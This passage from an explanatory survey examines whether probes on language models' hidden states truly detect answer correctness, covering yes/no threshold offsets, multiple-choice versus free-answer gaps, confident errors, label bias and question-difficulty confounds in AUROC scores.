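With yes/no questions and the same 60% of known answers, 20 of the 80 right answers are lucky, and the detector reaches only 0.875. If the model knows the answers to just 20% of a set of four-option questions, half of its right answers are lucky and the detector reaches 0.75. In free generation, a blind guess at a name or a date is almost never right, so L is close to 0. A probe could therefore score higher on free answers than on multiple choice even if it detects knowledge no better. These figures illustrate the size of the effect and are not strict limits for real data, because a model can often rule out an option or two and so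 rarely guesses blindly.

Guessing can also raise a probe's score when the model's guesses favour one letter. If the same model always picks A when it guesses, and the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, it still scores 70%, but all 30 of its wrong answers are A. Of its 70 right answers, 25 are A and 45 are B, C or D. A probe that reads only the chosen letter, and gives 0 to A and 1 to the others, gets an AUROC of (45 + 25 × ½)/70, or about 0.82. This probe would be useless on free answers. Real biases are weaker, but a simple way to check for them is to measure how well the letter alone predicts whether the answer is right.

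### A model that always says YES

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a task in which a yes/no format concealed almost everything the model had computed. The task used 600 short logic problems, covering 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas. The model saw a numbered list of premises and one candidate conclusion, and had to answer only YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Each problem appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with a version made invalid by a single edit, usually reversing a negation, for a total of 1,200 trials.

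Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES every time, which gave it an accuracy of exactly 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions, generated by fixed rules rather than a language model. Swapping the order of YES and NO in the prompt made no difference.

A linear probe on the model's hidden states nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure, so it could not succeed by memorising a structure. Word overlap between the premises and the conclusion gave an AUROC of only 0.759.

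Most of the knowledge that a probe could reach was also present in the model's output scores. The logit margin is the model's raw score for YES minus its raw score for NO, and a model forced to choose answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Valid conclusions mostly had higher margins than invalid ones, giving an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. But all 1,200 margins were positive, so the forced answer was always YES. On average, the margins were 4.6 standard deviations above zero, a distance that Villuri and colleagues call the threshold offset.

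They recovered much of the lost accuracy by counting the answer as YES only when the margin was above a single new cut-off, τ. Fitted on 29 structures, τ was about 2.93, and accuracy on the structures left out rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked just as well, but that requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The offset fell from +4.64 standard deviations to +0.01 and accuracy rose to about 82%, while the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have shifted the model's cut-off much more than they improved its logic. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, so the cut-off was not the only source of error.

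The offset depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 120 combinations of five models, three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). A cut-off fitted to one phrasing worked only partly on another.

The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, for example B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that doesn't. In these, the larger models' margins could be reversed. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but favoured the wrong letter. Changing the cut-off can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of the scores, and accuracy stayed at about 50% after the correction. A model can therefore judge validity very well and still fail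 to match its judgement to the right letter.

#### How much of it was logic?

A probe can reach a high AUROC without detecting a logical judgement, because an edited sentence can sound wrong by itself. Villuri and colleagues therefore removed the premises and trained a probe on the model's hidden states for the candidate conclusion alone. It reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the matching probe with premises. For conclusions with an added negation, the candidate alone gave 0.933. The premises mattered most when the edit only swapped who did what, which keeps the words the same and the sentence plausible. In those cases, the probe scored 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. So part of the signal reflects the logic, but the headline figure of 0.964 overstates that part.

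They also designed a task in which the candidate answer alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the candidate states its final position. Each false position was the true end point of some other path, and a probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES to every candidate. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was hardly any correctness signal to find. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

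The results on these short paths are a reason for caution about the claim that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output. The margin's lead over guessing was more than four fifths of the probe's in the logic task (0.387 versus 0.464), but less than half in the maze (0.087 versus 0.204). The probe added more in the maze, which had the better controls, although both signals there were weak.

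#### Larger models and a different failure

The offset problem disappeared in larger models from the same family, but another problem took its place.

| Measure on the 1,200 logic trials | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice of YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC, logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
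| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy, margin with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

When the 8B model could reply freely, 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted these as wrong. It answered 93.7% of the rest correctly. The 8B model scored below the 4B model on free replies mostly because it sometimes failed to follow the instruction about the answer, so those scores alone would make it look worse at logic.

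The offset doesn't seem to come from training models to please people. The 0.6B model already had an offset of +2.6 standard deviations before instruction training, and the 4B model had almost none at that stage.

The experiment covers two synthetic tasks in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not alter the hidden states to see whether the answers changed. Its design also depends on the yes/no format. A free answer has no fixed pair of tokens to compare, so there is no single margin to correct, and a probe must be compared with less convenient measures of confidence. When Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves, they could not show that probes outperformed simple features of the visible text.

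### Right in one format, wrong in the other

These effects suggest that the same model will often get the same question right in one format and wrong in another. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), using a day's worth of news questions in six languages. Six chatbots with web search answered each question twice, once with five answer options and once without. Three language models graded the free answers, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them.

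Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on the grader. The gap was about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22 for GPT-4o mini, so weaker systems gained more from the options. The chatbots ranked in the same order either way, which is reassuring if the goal is only to compare systems, but a correctness probe needs a label for each answer.

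The paper doesn't report how many individual pairs changed, but the averages give a minimum. The gap in accuracy is the share of pairs that were right only with options minus the share that were right only without them, so at least 16% of the pairs, or roughly 134, must have been right with options and wrong without them.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found a similar gap on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. In other studies the gap is sometimes reversed, as in the clinical cases of Fraile Navarro and colleagues. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, also found a reversed gap when they gave seven chatbots six patient cases, each in both formats and with the same medical images.

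| Material | With options | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| News, six chatbots (Suzgun and colleagues) | 86.9% | 70.2–71.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond, average of 11 models (*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) | 66% | 51% |
| Triage, Gemma 3 4B (Fraile Navarro and colleagues) | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| Triage, Gemma 3 12B (Fraile Navarro and colleagues) | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Six patient cases, seven chatbots (Sharma and colleagues) | 19% | 29% |

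Averages can hide changes that cancel out. Of the 42 pairs in the ClinEdge comparison, 16 had different verdicts in the two formats, with 10 passing only as free answers and 6 only as multiple choice. The sample is small, and six of the 10 pairs that passed only as free answers came from a single case about the neck. Each chatbot also answered each version only once, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The grading differed too, since a multiple-choice answer with the right option still failed if its reasoning was faulty.

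*LongAudioSpan* (2026) measures more directly how well one format predicts the other. Its questions are about long audio recordings, and graders scored the open answers against a rubric. Whether a model chose the right option distinguished its better open answers from its worse ones with an AUROC of only 0.65. In most disagreements, models were right only in multiple choice, but in some they gave the right open answer and then picked a more dramatic wrong option.

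Researchers who carry multiple-choice labels over to free answers would therefore be scoring their probe against the wrong labels. On the news questions, even a detector that identified every correct free answer without error would get an AUROC of at most about 0.91 against the multiple-choice labels. This upper limit assumes that no answer was right only in free form. In that case, 71.1 of the 86.9 points that count as right in multiple choice would get a score of 1, and the other 15.8 would tie with the wrong answers, giving an AUROC of (71.1 + 15.8 × ½)/86.9. Any answers that were right only in free form would lower it further.

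New labels are also somewhat uncertain, because someone has to decide what counts as the same answer. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions in their two natural-language benchmarks, often because a question made sense only with its options. In the GPQA-Diamond comparison, five language models judged the free answers to 79 questions. On 10 of them, all 18 tested models were wrong. That number rose to 19 when a right answer needed every judge's approval, and fell to 3 when one judge's approval was enough.

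## Can correctness be read when the model writes its own short answer?

Correctness can be read in most experiments, but the score depends heavily on where the probe reads and which questions the researchers include. These experiments apply the relearning test to answers the model writes itself, usually a name, a number or a sentence or two.

### Where to read

The token at which a probe reads the model's hidden state limits what it can find. At the end of the question, a probe can at best estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. At the answer token, such as "Canberra" in a reply about Australia's capital, it can also detect how well that answer fits the question. The last token of the reply comes after the answer, but its hidden state also has to help predict the next token, which may have little to do with the answer.

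Orgad and colleagues compared these positions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on ten datasets, and let the models answer at any length. They dropped refusals and used separate data to choose the best layer for each position. The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, in that order. Winobias tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to.

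| Detector | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Pronouns (Winobias) | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Probe, exact answer token | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
| Probe, last token of reply | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.82 |
| No probe, lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.89 |

The probe scored highest at the exact answer token in every column. Compared with reading at the end of the question, this raised the score by at least 0.20 in maths but by less than 0.10 in trivia, so most of what the probe could find in trivia was already present before the model had written anything. For Llama 3 on trivia, the probe was only slightly better than the lowest logit.

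Locating the exact answer takes a second model, which is inconvenient for a monitor. Orgad and colleagues prompted theirs with a few worked examples. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes reading the last token of the first sentence instead, because models often state the answer there. It attributes the weak results at the end of a reply to the text often having drifted off topic or begun to repeat itself by then.

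In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated where the signal at the answer token comes from. They trained probes on the answers of 12 models, then stopped later tokens from drawing on the question's key words. For some answers, this flipped the probe's prediction. For the others, the prediction hardly changed, even when the researchers deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The answers whose predictions flipped were more often right and tended to concern better-known subjects.

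The probe seems to rely on the match between question and answer when the model has learned the fact, and on the answer's text alone when it hasn't. But a reply such as "It is Columbia" is neither right nor wrong without a question. If the probe's prediction doesn't depend on the question, it is probably based on something that merely accompanies mistakes, such as an obscure name or the way the model words a guess.

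### Before the first word of the answer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read only the last token of the question. If w is the difference between the average hidden states for questions the model got right and wrong, and μ is the midpoint between the two averages, the score of a hidden state h is

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

which is positive on the "right" side of the midpoint and negative on the other. They avoided multiple choice because lucky guesses would have contaminated the labels. They found the direction on trivia questions for six models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tested it on other kinds of question without retraining. They compared the direction with their text-only classifier and with the confidence that each model stated as a percentage. The table shows the range of AUROCs over the six models.

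| Test questions | Direction from trivia | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

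A stronger text classifier, built from decision trees, beat the hidden-state direction on trivia for all six models, scoring 0.83 to 0.90. The direction did better on unfamiliar questions about cities, birth years, medals and sums, where it beat every baseline in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The text classifier had presumably learned which trivia topics a model is bad at, which helps little on other subjects such as Olympic medals.

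Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt asked for an answer in a set form. These replies had the lowest scores, partly because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted them as wrong when they computed the direction. But they also scored lower than wrong guesses, which had the same label. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring right answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while one high-scoring wrong answer put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late. The researchers interpret the direction as a measure of confidence, which seems right, but familiarity with the subject would explain these examples equally well.

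The failure on GSM8K seems specific to that direction. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed a new direction from GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0.50 to between 0.65 and 0.67. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on maths problems and did better still. For two models specialised in maths, the probes had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.79, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for a classifier based on the words in the question. For a small general model, however, the probe's AUROC of 0.68 was worse than the 0.73 they got from question length alone.

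They also found that this early prediction gets worse when a model reasons for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. With longer reasoning, more of the computation that determines the outcome happens after the probe is applied. But a non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still present.

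### Predicting uncertainty instead

A model that doesn't know an answer will often give a different one each time it samples. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, computed it by sampling ten answers to a question and putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" do. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

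H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose seven of ten answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed.

Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from a single hidden state whether a question has high or low semantic entropy. Training requires repeated sampling but no answer key. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95 on hidden states from near the end of short replies, and did only slightly worse on those from the end of the question. In one test, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained with such passages.

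The answer format could still inflate the probe's scores. The scores for Llama 2 7B were suspiciously high on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe was just detecting the dataset's many yes/no questions, which leave little room for answers to differ.

These probes predicted correctness about as well as probes trained on correctness labels when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. On new datasets, they did better by 2 to 10 AUROC points, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that training on correctness labels makes a probe more likely to learn quirks of its dataset, such as which subjects the model is weak in, whereas uncertainty is a property of the model itself. If they are right, much of the signal that transfers between datasets is uncertainty, and an uncertainty detector will miss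 mistakes that the model makes consistently.

### Confident mistakes

TruthfulQA is full of such mistakes because it focuses on common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers on this benchmark with an AUROC of only 0.58, while probes trained on correctness scored 0.77 to 0.92. This suggests the probes can detect more than uncertainty, but true and false answers in TruthfulQA also differ in wording, which could account for some of the gap.

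Orgad and colleagues also found that confident errors are harder to detect from hidden states. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers from the hidden states of a single reply. The probes identified questions that produced more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

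Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied this difference more directly. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might wrongly write "Chicago" because that city often appears near Obama's name, or it might guess a city for a person it knows nothing about. To separate these two mistakes, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

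| Detector | Unassociated errors, Llama / Mistral | Associated errors, Llama / Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.63 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.46 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, even if the result is false. Their selection method somewhat favours this conclusion, because they classed errors as associated when they internally resembled right answers. The probe still beat answer probability by about 0.2 on these errors, so it kept some of the signal.

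Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes overall, but about 29% of its mistakes on the most popular subjects. A probe that looks reliable on obscure trivia may therefore do worse on the subjects people ask about most.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

So it matters which wrong answers go into a test. Azaria and Mitchell made their false statements by inserting random values into true ones. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reproduced their results, then made the task more realistic in two ways.

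They first replaced the random values with ones that were plausible according to the tested model. For each true statement, they listed the alternatives in the same table and computed each version's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. They drew the false version from alternatives whose perplexity was at most 10% higher than the true statement's. They also dropped facts the model seemed not to have learned, so each model got its own dataset. The classifier from the original study still worked fairly well. At its best layer in Llama 2 7B, its accuracy fell from 83% on the old statements to 74% on the new ones, or 77% after retraining.

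The other dataset used answers that the models wrote themselves. Each model answered every trivia question ten times, GPT-4o mini labelled the answers, and the researchers kept only questions that the model got right about half the time. They retrained the classifier on answers to questions from all but one of the trivia websites and tested it on the remaining website's questions. Average accuracy was at most 59% for Llama 2 7B and 58% for OPT-6.7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjusting the classifier's cut-off didn't help.

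This is much worse than the AUROC of 0.85 that Orgad and colleagues report on trivia. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Servedio and colleagues measured accuracy, used older models and read the last token instead of the exact answer. But the most important difference is probably that they chose questions the model gets right half the time, so a probe can't succeed by distinguishing questions the model can answer from those it can't. This suggests question difficulty contributes a good deal to the higher scores.

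It can't be the whole explanation, because Orgad and colleagues also found a signal among answers to a single question. They used the probe at the exact answer token to choose the highest-scoring of the 30 sampled answers. This was more accurate than the model's default answer, a random choice or the most common answer on trivia, pronoun and maths questions. Accuracy improved little on questions the model usually got right, but rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

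Some of that gain comes from how Orgad and colleagues grouped the questions. If a model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, choosing its most common answer will usually select that wrong answer. The result is still good evidence that hidden states can favour a right answer while the model usually writes a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues use the procedure to diagnose errors and don't propose it as a way to correct them.

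### One signal or several?

Probes retrained on each dataset may not find the same signal every time. Orgad and colleagues tested their probes on one another's datasets and found useful transfer mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. If a probe ranked answers the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.3, they counted it as 0.7, so no score could fall below 0.5. This rule could only raise scores, so the weak transfer they found is quite strong evidence against a single signal for all tasks.

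In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 16 datasets on models with up to 14 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all the probes' directions were almost at right angles to each other, and most probes did little better than chance on other datasets. Maths was an exception in Qwen2.5-7B, where probes trained on three sets of maths word problems worked on one another. Probes also transferred better in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, so poor transfer between datasets is not a fixed property of language models.

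These results may exaggerate the fragmentation for two reasons. First, unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so noisy estimates of one shared direction can look unrelated too. Second, Cohen and colleagues measured transfer by accuracy, which can be misleading because it depends on the cut-off. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results for Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked answers about cities well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy with a cut-off from the training data was exactly 50%.

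The experiments suggest that different kinds of question partly share a direction. One direction can rank answers to several kinds of factual question, but harder maths problems seem to need another. Only the transfer test, not relearning, can show whether multiple-choice and true/false questions share a direction with free answers.

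## Can a probe score well without reading correctness?

A correctness probe learns whatever property of the hidden states best separates right answers from wrong ones. Hidden states also carry information about the question, the text so far and the likely next token, so that property may not be correctness. If wrong answers tend to be shorter, less probable or attached to harder questions, a probe can reach a high AUROC by detecting length, probability or difficulty. It may then succeed or fail in free generation for reasons that have little to do with correctness. The added-value test can reveal that a probe relies on such properties if the baseline has access to the same information.

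### What the text gives away

Some of the clearest cases come from benchmarks for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or lack support in the source material. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six of these benchmarks, four of which put ready-made right and wrong answers into the prompt. On HaluEval, one of those four, a probe on the changes in hidden states between layers had an AUROC of 0.96. A text-similarity score with no access to the model reached 0.98, so the probe's result doesn't show that it read correctness. When the model generated its own answers instead, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.62.

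Probes did much better on HaluBench, a benchmark of freely written answers, where two kinds averaged 0.88 over twelve models. It is unclear how much of that score could be reached from the text alone, because *PARALLAX* gives the text-similarity score on HaluBench as about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another. On RAGTruth, where answers have to stick to supplied documents, the same two kinds of probe scored about 0.47 on Llama 3.3 70B, no better than guessing. Both benchmarks seem to come with fixed answers and labels, so most of the models were probably processing text that other models had written.

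Villuri and colleagues ran a more relevant test, using logic problems like those in their yes/no experiment but having the models write the conclusion themselves. Two strong language models graded the answers and agreed on 99% to 100% of them. The researchers then compared probes with a classifier that used only ten features of the written answer, such as its length, its format and whether it looked complete. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probe. Adding hidden states to the ten features did not improve the classifier.

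These small models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a classifier could detect many failures from incomplete text without evaluating the logic. Such cues would be much less useful for larger models whose wrong conclusions are as complete as their right ones. Right answers were also rare (5.5% by the strict standard), which makes any AUROC less certain.

Villuri and colleagues point out that the result doesn't rule out a correctness signal in the hidden states. But this kind of experiment can't establish one, because the visible answer explains the probe's success equally well. A similar problem appears in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), where a simple rule based on length beat both tested probes in all 20 runs.

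### Labels that create a signal

Villuri and colleagues had first labelled the written conclusions with a simpler method, which counted a conclusion as correct if it contained enough of the expected keywords. This method marked 15.7% of the conclusions correct, almost three times as many as strict grading did. Probes predicted the keyword labels with an AUROC of 0.856, and the ten text features predicted them with an AUROC of 0.870.

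Part of this signal came from the labels. An answer's length and form partly determine whether it contains the expected keywords, so anything that tracks length and form will predict the label. Testing on new problems doesn't reveal the mistake, because the same labelling rule applies there. A probe can therefore pass a transfer test by predicting the grader's labels without detecting correctness.

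Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) worked out how labelling errors affect a detector's measured AUROC in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, the measured AUROC moves towards 0.5, but no detector gains an unfair advantage. If the errors and the scores share a cause, such as answer length, the measured AUROC can be too high or too low, and collecting more data won't fix it.

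A small example shows how a useless detector can benefit. Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and half of each group are right. A detector that prefers short answers then has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now let the labelling rule recognise all 25 right short answers but only 10 of the 25 right long ones, because the extra words dilute the overlap with the reference answer. The rule labels 35 answers right (25 short, 10 long) and 65 wrong (25 short, 40 long). Counting ties as half, the detector's measured AUROC is

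(25 × 40 + ½ × (25 × 25 + 10 × 40)) / (35 × 65) ≈ 0.66

The detector has gained 0.16 without learning anything about correctness. Santilli and colleagues saw the same effect in real data, where answer length competed well with proper uncertainty measures when labels came from word overlap, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers.

The choice of labels also changed the scores of methods that read hidden states. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested EigenScore, which measures how much a model's hidden states vary over repeated answers to a question. For Mistral 7B on real Google searches, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.873 with word-overlap labels and 0.669 with labels from a language-model judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.816 and 0.686. EigenScore isn't trained on labels, so it can benefit from a bias in them only if it happens to share that bias, whereas a trained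 probe can also learn the bias from the labels.

Santilli and colleagues found that language-model judges agreed with human graders more closely than most other methods did, but warned against using the same model as both judge and detector, because its errors would then affect both the detector's scores and the correctness labels used to evaluate them.

### What the output already contains

In the yes/no logic task, the logit margin contained most of the information the probe found, despite the threshold offset. Free answers have no such margin, but correctness can also be predicted from token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and the model's stated confidence. A probe that outperforms one of these measures may still add little to all three combined.

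Adding hidden states can even make a detector worse. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.770 to 0.833 for 33 features that require no access to hidden states, and 0.748 to 0.793 after adding hidden states. Extra information can't reduce what an ideal classifier could predict, so the drop shows how easily thousands of noisy inputs can obscure a few useful ones. In an early version of the combined detector in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a compression step left the simple features with almost no weight, so the "combined" score was in effect a score for hidden states alone.

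Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, designed their comparison to avoid both problems. They grouped everything available without hidden states into five blocks:

- the answer itself, such as the chosen letter
- surface features, such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement between samples, plus stated confidence in the open task
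- the prompt

They trained one classifier on each of the five blocks and another to combine the scores, a method called stacking. They then gave the combining classifier a sixth score, from a linear probe on hidden states, and measured how much the AUROC rose.

They did this for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and two cybersecurity tasks. In open recall, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and wrote its official identifier. In multiple choice, it picked one of four options.

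| Task and model | Five blocks | Hidden states alone | All six | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Open recall, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. Hidden states alone had their highest AUROC in open recall but added the least there, so a probe's own AUROC is a poor guide to how much it adds.

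The gain from hidden states depends heavily on what the baseline includes. When Li and colleagues removed the block with token probabilities and agreement between samples, the gain for Qwen in multiple choice rose from 0.029 to 0.257. The complete detector got worse, falling from 0.849 to 0.825, but the baseline fell much further, to 0.568. A study that compared hidden states with only the remaining four blocks could therefore have reported a much larger gain from a worse detector. Llama's answers often included an explanation of the chosen option, and adding that explanation to the baseline reduced Llama's gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

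The experiment can't show that hidden states add more in multiple choice than in free answers, because the two tasks differ in much more than format. A multiple-choice answer had to be right, whereas an open answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist in the official catalogue. An existing identifier for the wrong technique passed.

The open task's label also depends directly on the identifier. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifier reached an AUROC of 0.983. The classifier may have partly memorised which identifiers were fake, because the same ones could appear in both training and test data. The researchers wanted to test on unseen identifiers but could not, because 99.2% of the answers were linked through shared prompts or identifiers. They also planned a formal comparison of the two tasks, but fed the wrong predictions into it and rightly discarded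 the result.

With a baseline of 0.9889, the largest possible gain in open recall was 0.0111. Garg's scale is more informative here because it measures the gain as a share of the gap between the five-block score and 1. Adding hidden states closes about 14% of that gap in open recall for both models. In multiple choice, it closes about 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama, though Llama's figure falls to 17% once the baseline includes its explanations. Most of the apparent difference between the tasks disappears on this scale. The tasks still differ, so this doesn't show that hidden states are equally useful in both formats, but the small gain in open recall is not evidence that free generation destroys the signal.

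### Easy questions and hard questions

A probe can also score well by recognising which questions the model tends to get right. For example, if a benchmark mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training, the model will usually answer questions that mention a recent year incorrectly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a correctness probe may then learn only to detect recent events. Its remedy is to add obscure questions about earlier facts, so that an early date no longer implies a right answer.

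Villuri and colleagues found a similar effect in their written conclusions. Four difficulty-related features, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted success on new problems better than any probe that read hidden states before the answer began.

#### Splitting the score

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for how difficulty enters a score. Among the pairs of right and wrong attempts that AUROC compares, let λ be the share in which both attempts are at the same question. The score then splits into two parts:

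pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

A predictor whose only input is the question gives every attempt at that question the same score. Every pair of attempts at the same question is tied, so the predictor's within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. Its between-question AUROC can still be close to 1.

Suppose a model attempts two tasks ten times each. It solves the easy one nine times and the hard one once. That gives ten right and ten wrong attempts, and therefore 100 pairs:

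| Right attempt | Wrong attempt | Pairs | Correct order if the easy task always scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard task | Hard task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |

The predictor orders 90 of the 100 pairs correctly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.900. It uses no information about individual attempts, so its within-question AUROC is 0.500. In the formula, λ is 0.18 and the between-question AUROC is 81/82.

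In larger datasets, the within-question part of the pooled score almost vanishes. With 100 equally hard questions and the same number of attempts at each, λ is 0.01, so improving the within-question AUROC from 0.5 to 1.0 would raise the pooled score by only 0.005. With one attempt per question, a common design, λ is 0 and the pooled score includes no within-question comparisons. A probe that detects only difficulty could therefore reach a pooled AUROC of 0.9 in such a study.

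#### How high can difficulty alone score?

Bulut tested this on 192,315 public answers by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 91,573 maths problems. The predictor scored each answer by how often the *other* answers to the same problem were right. For 92% of the problems, it had only one other answer to go on. It still had a pooled AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 published for probes of reasoning models. On GPQA-Diamond, where Llama 3.3 70B answered each of 64 questions 256 times, the same method reached 0.917.

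This predictor has an unfair advantage because it uses graded answers to the same question, which aren't available when a new question arrives. The figures therefore show how much of a given probe's score could be due to question difficulty, but not how much actually is.

To answer that, Bulut reconstructed a published experiment by Joey David, in which a probe on hidden states predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. The reconstruction used 128 maths problems, each with 256 existing answers from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Bulut passed the text of these answers through the model again to recover the hidden states, then trained a linear probe on them and tested it on problems not used in training.

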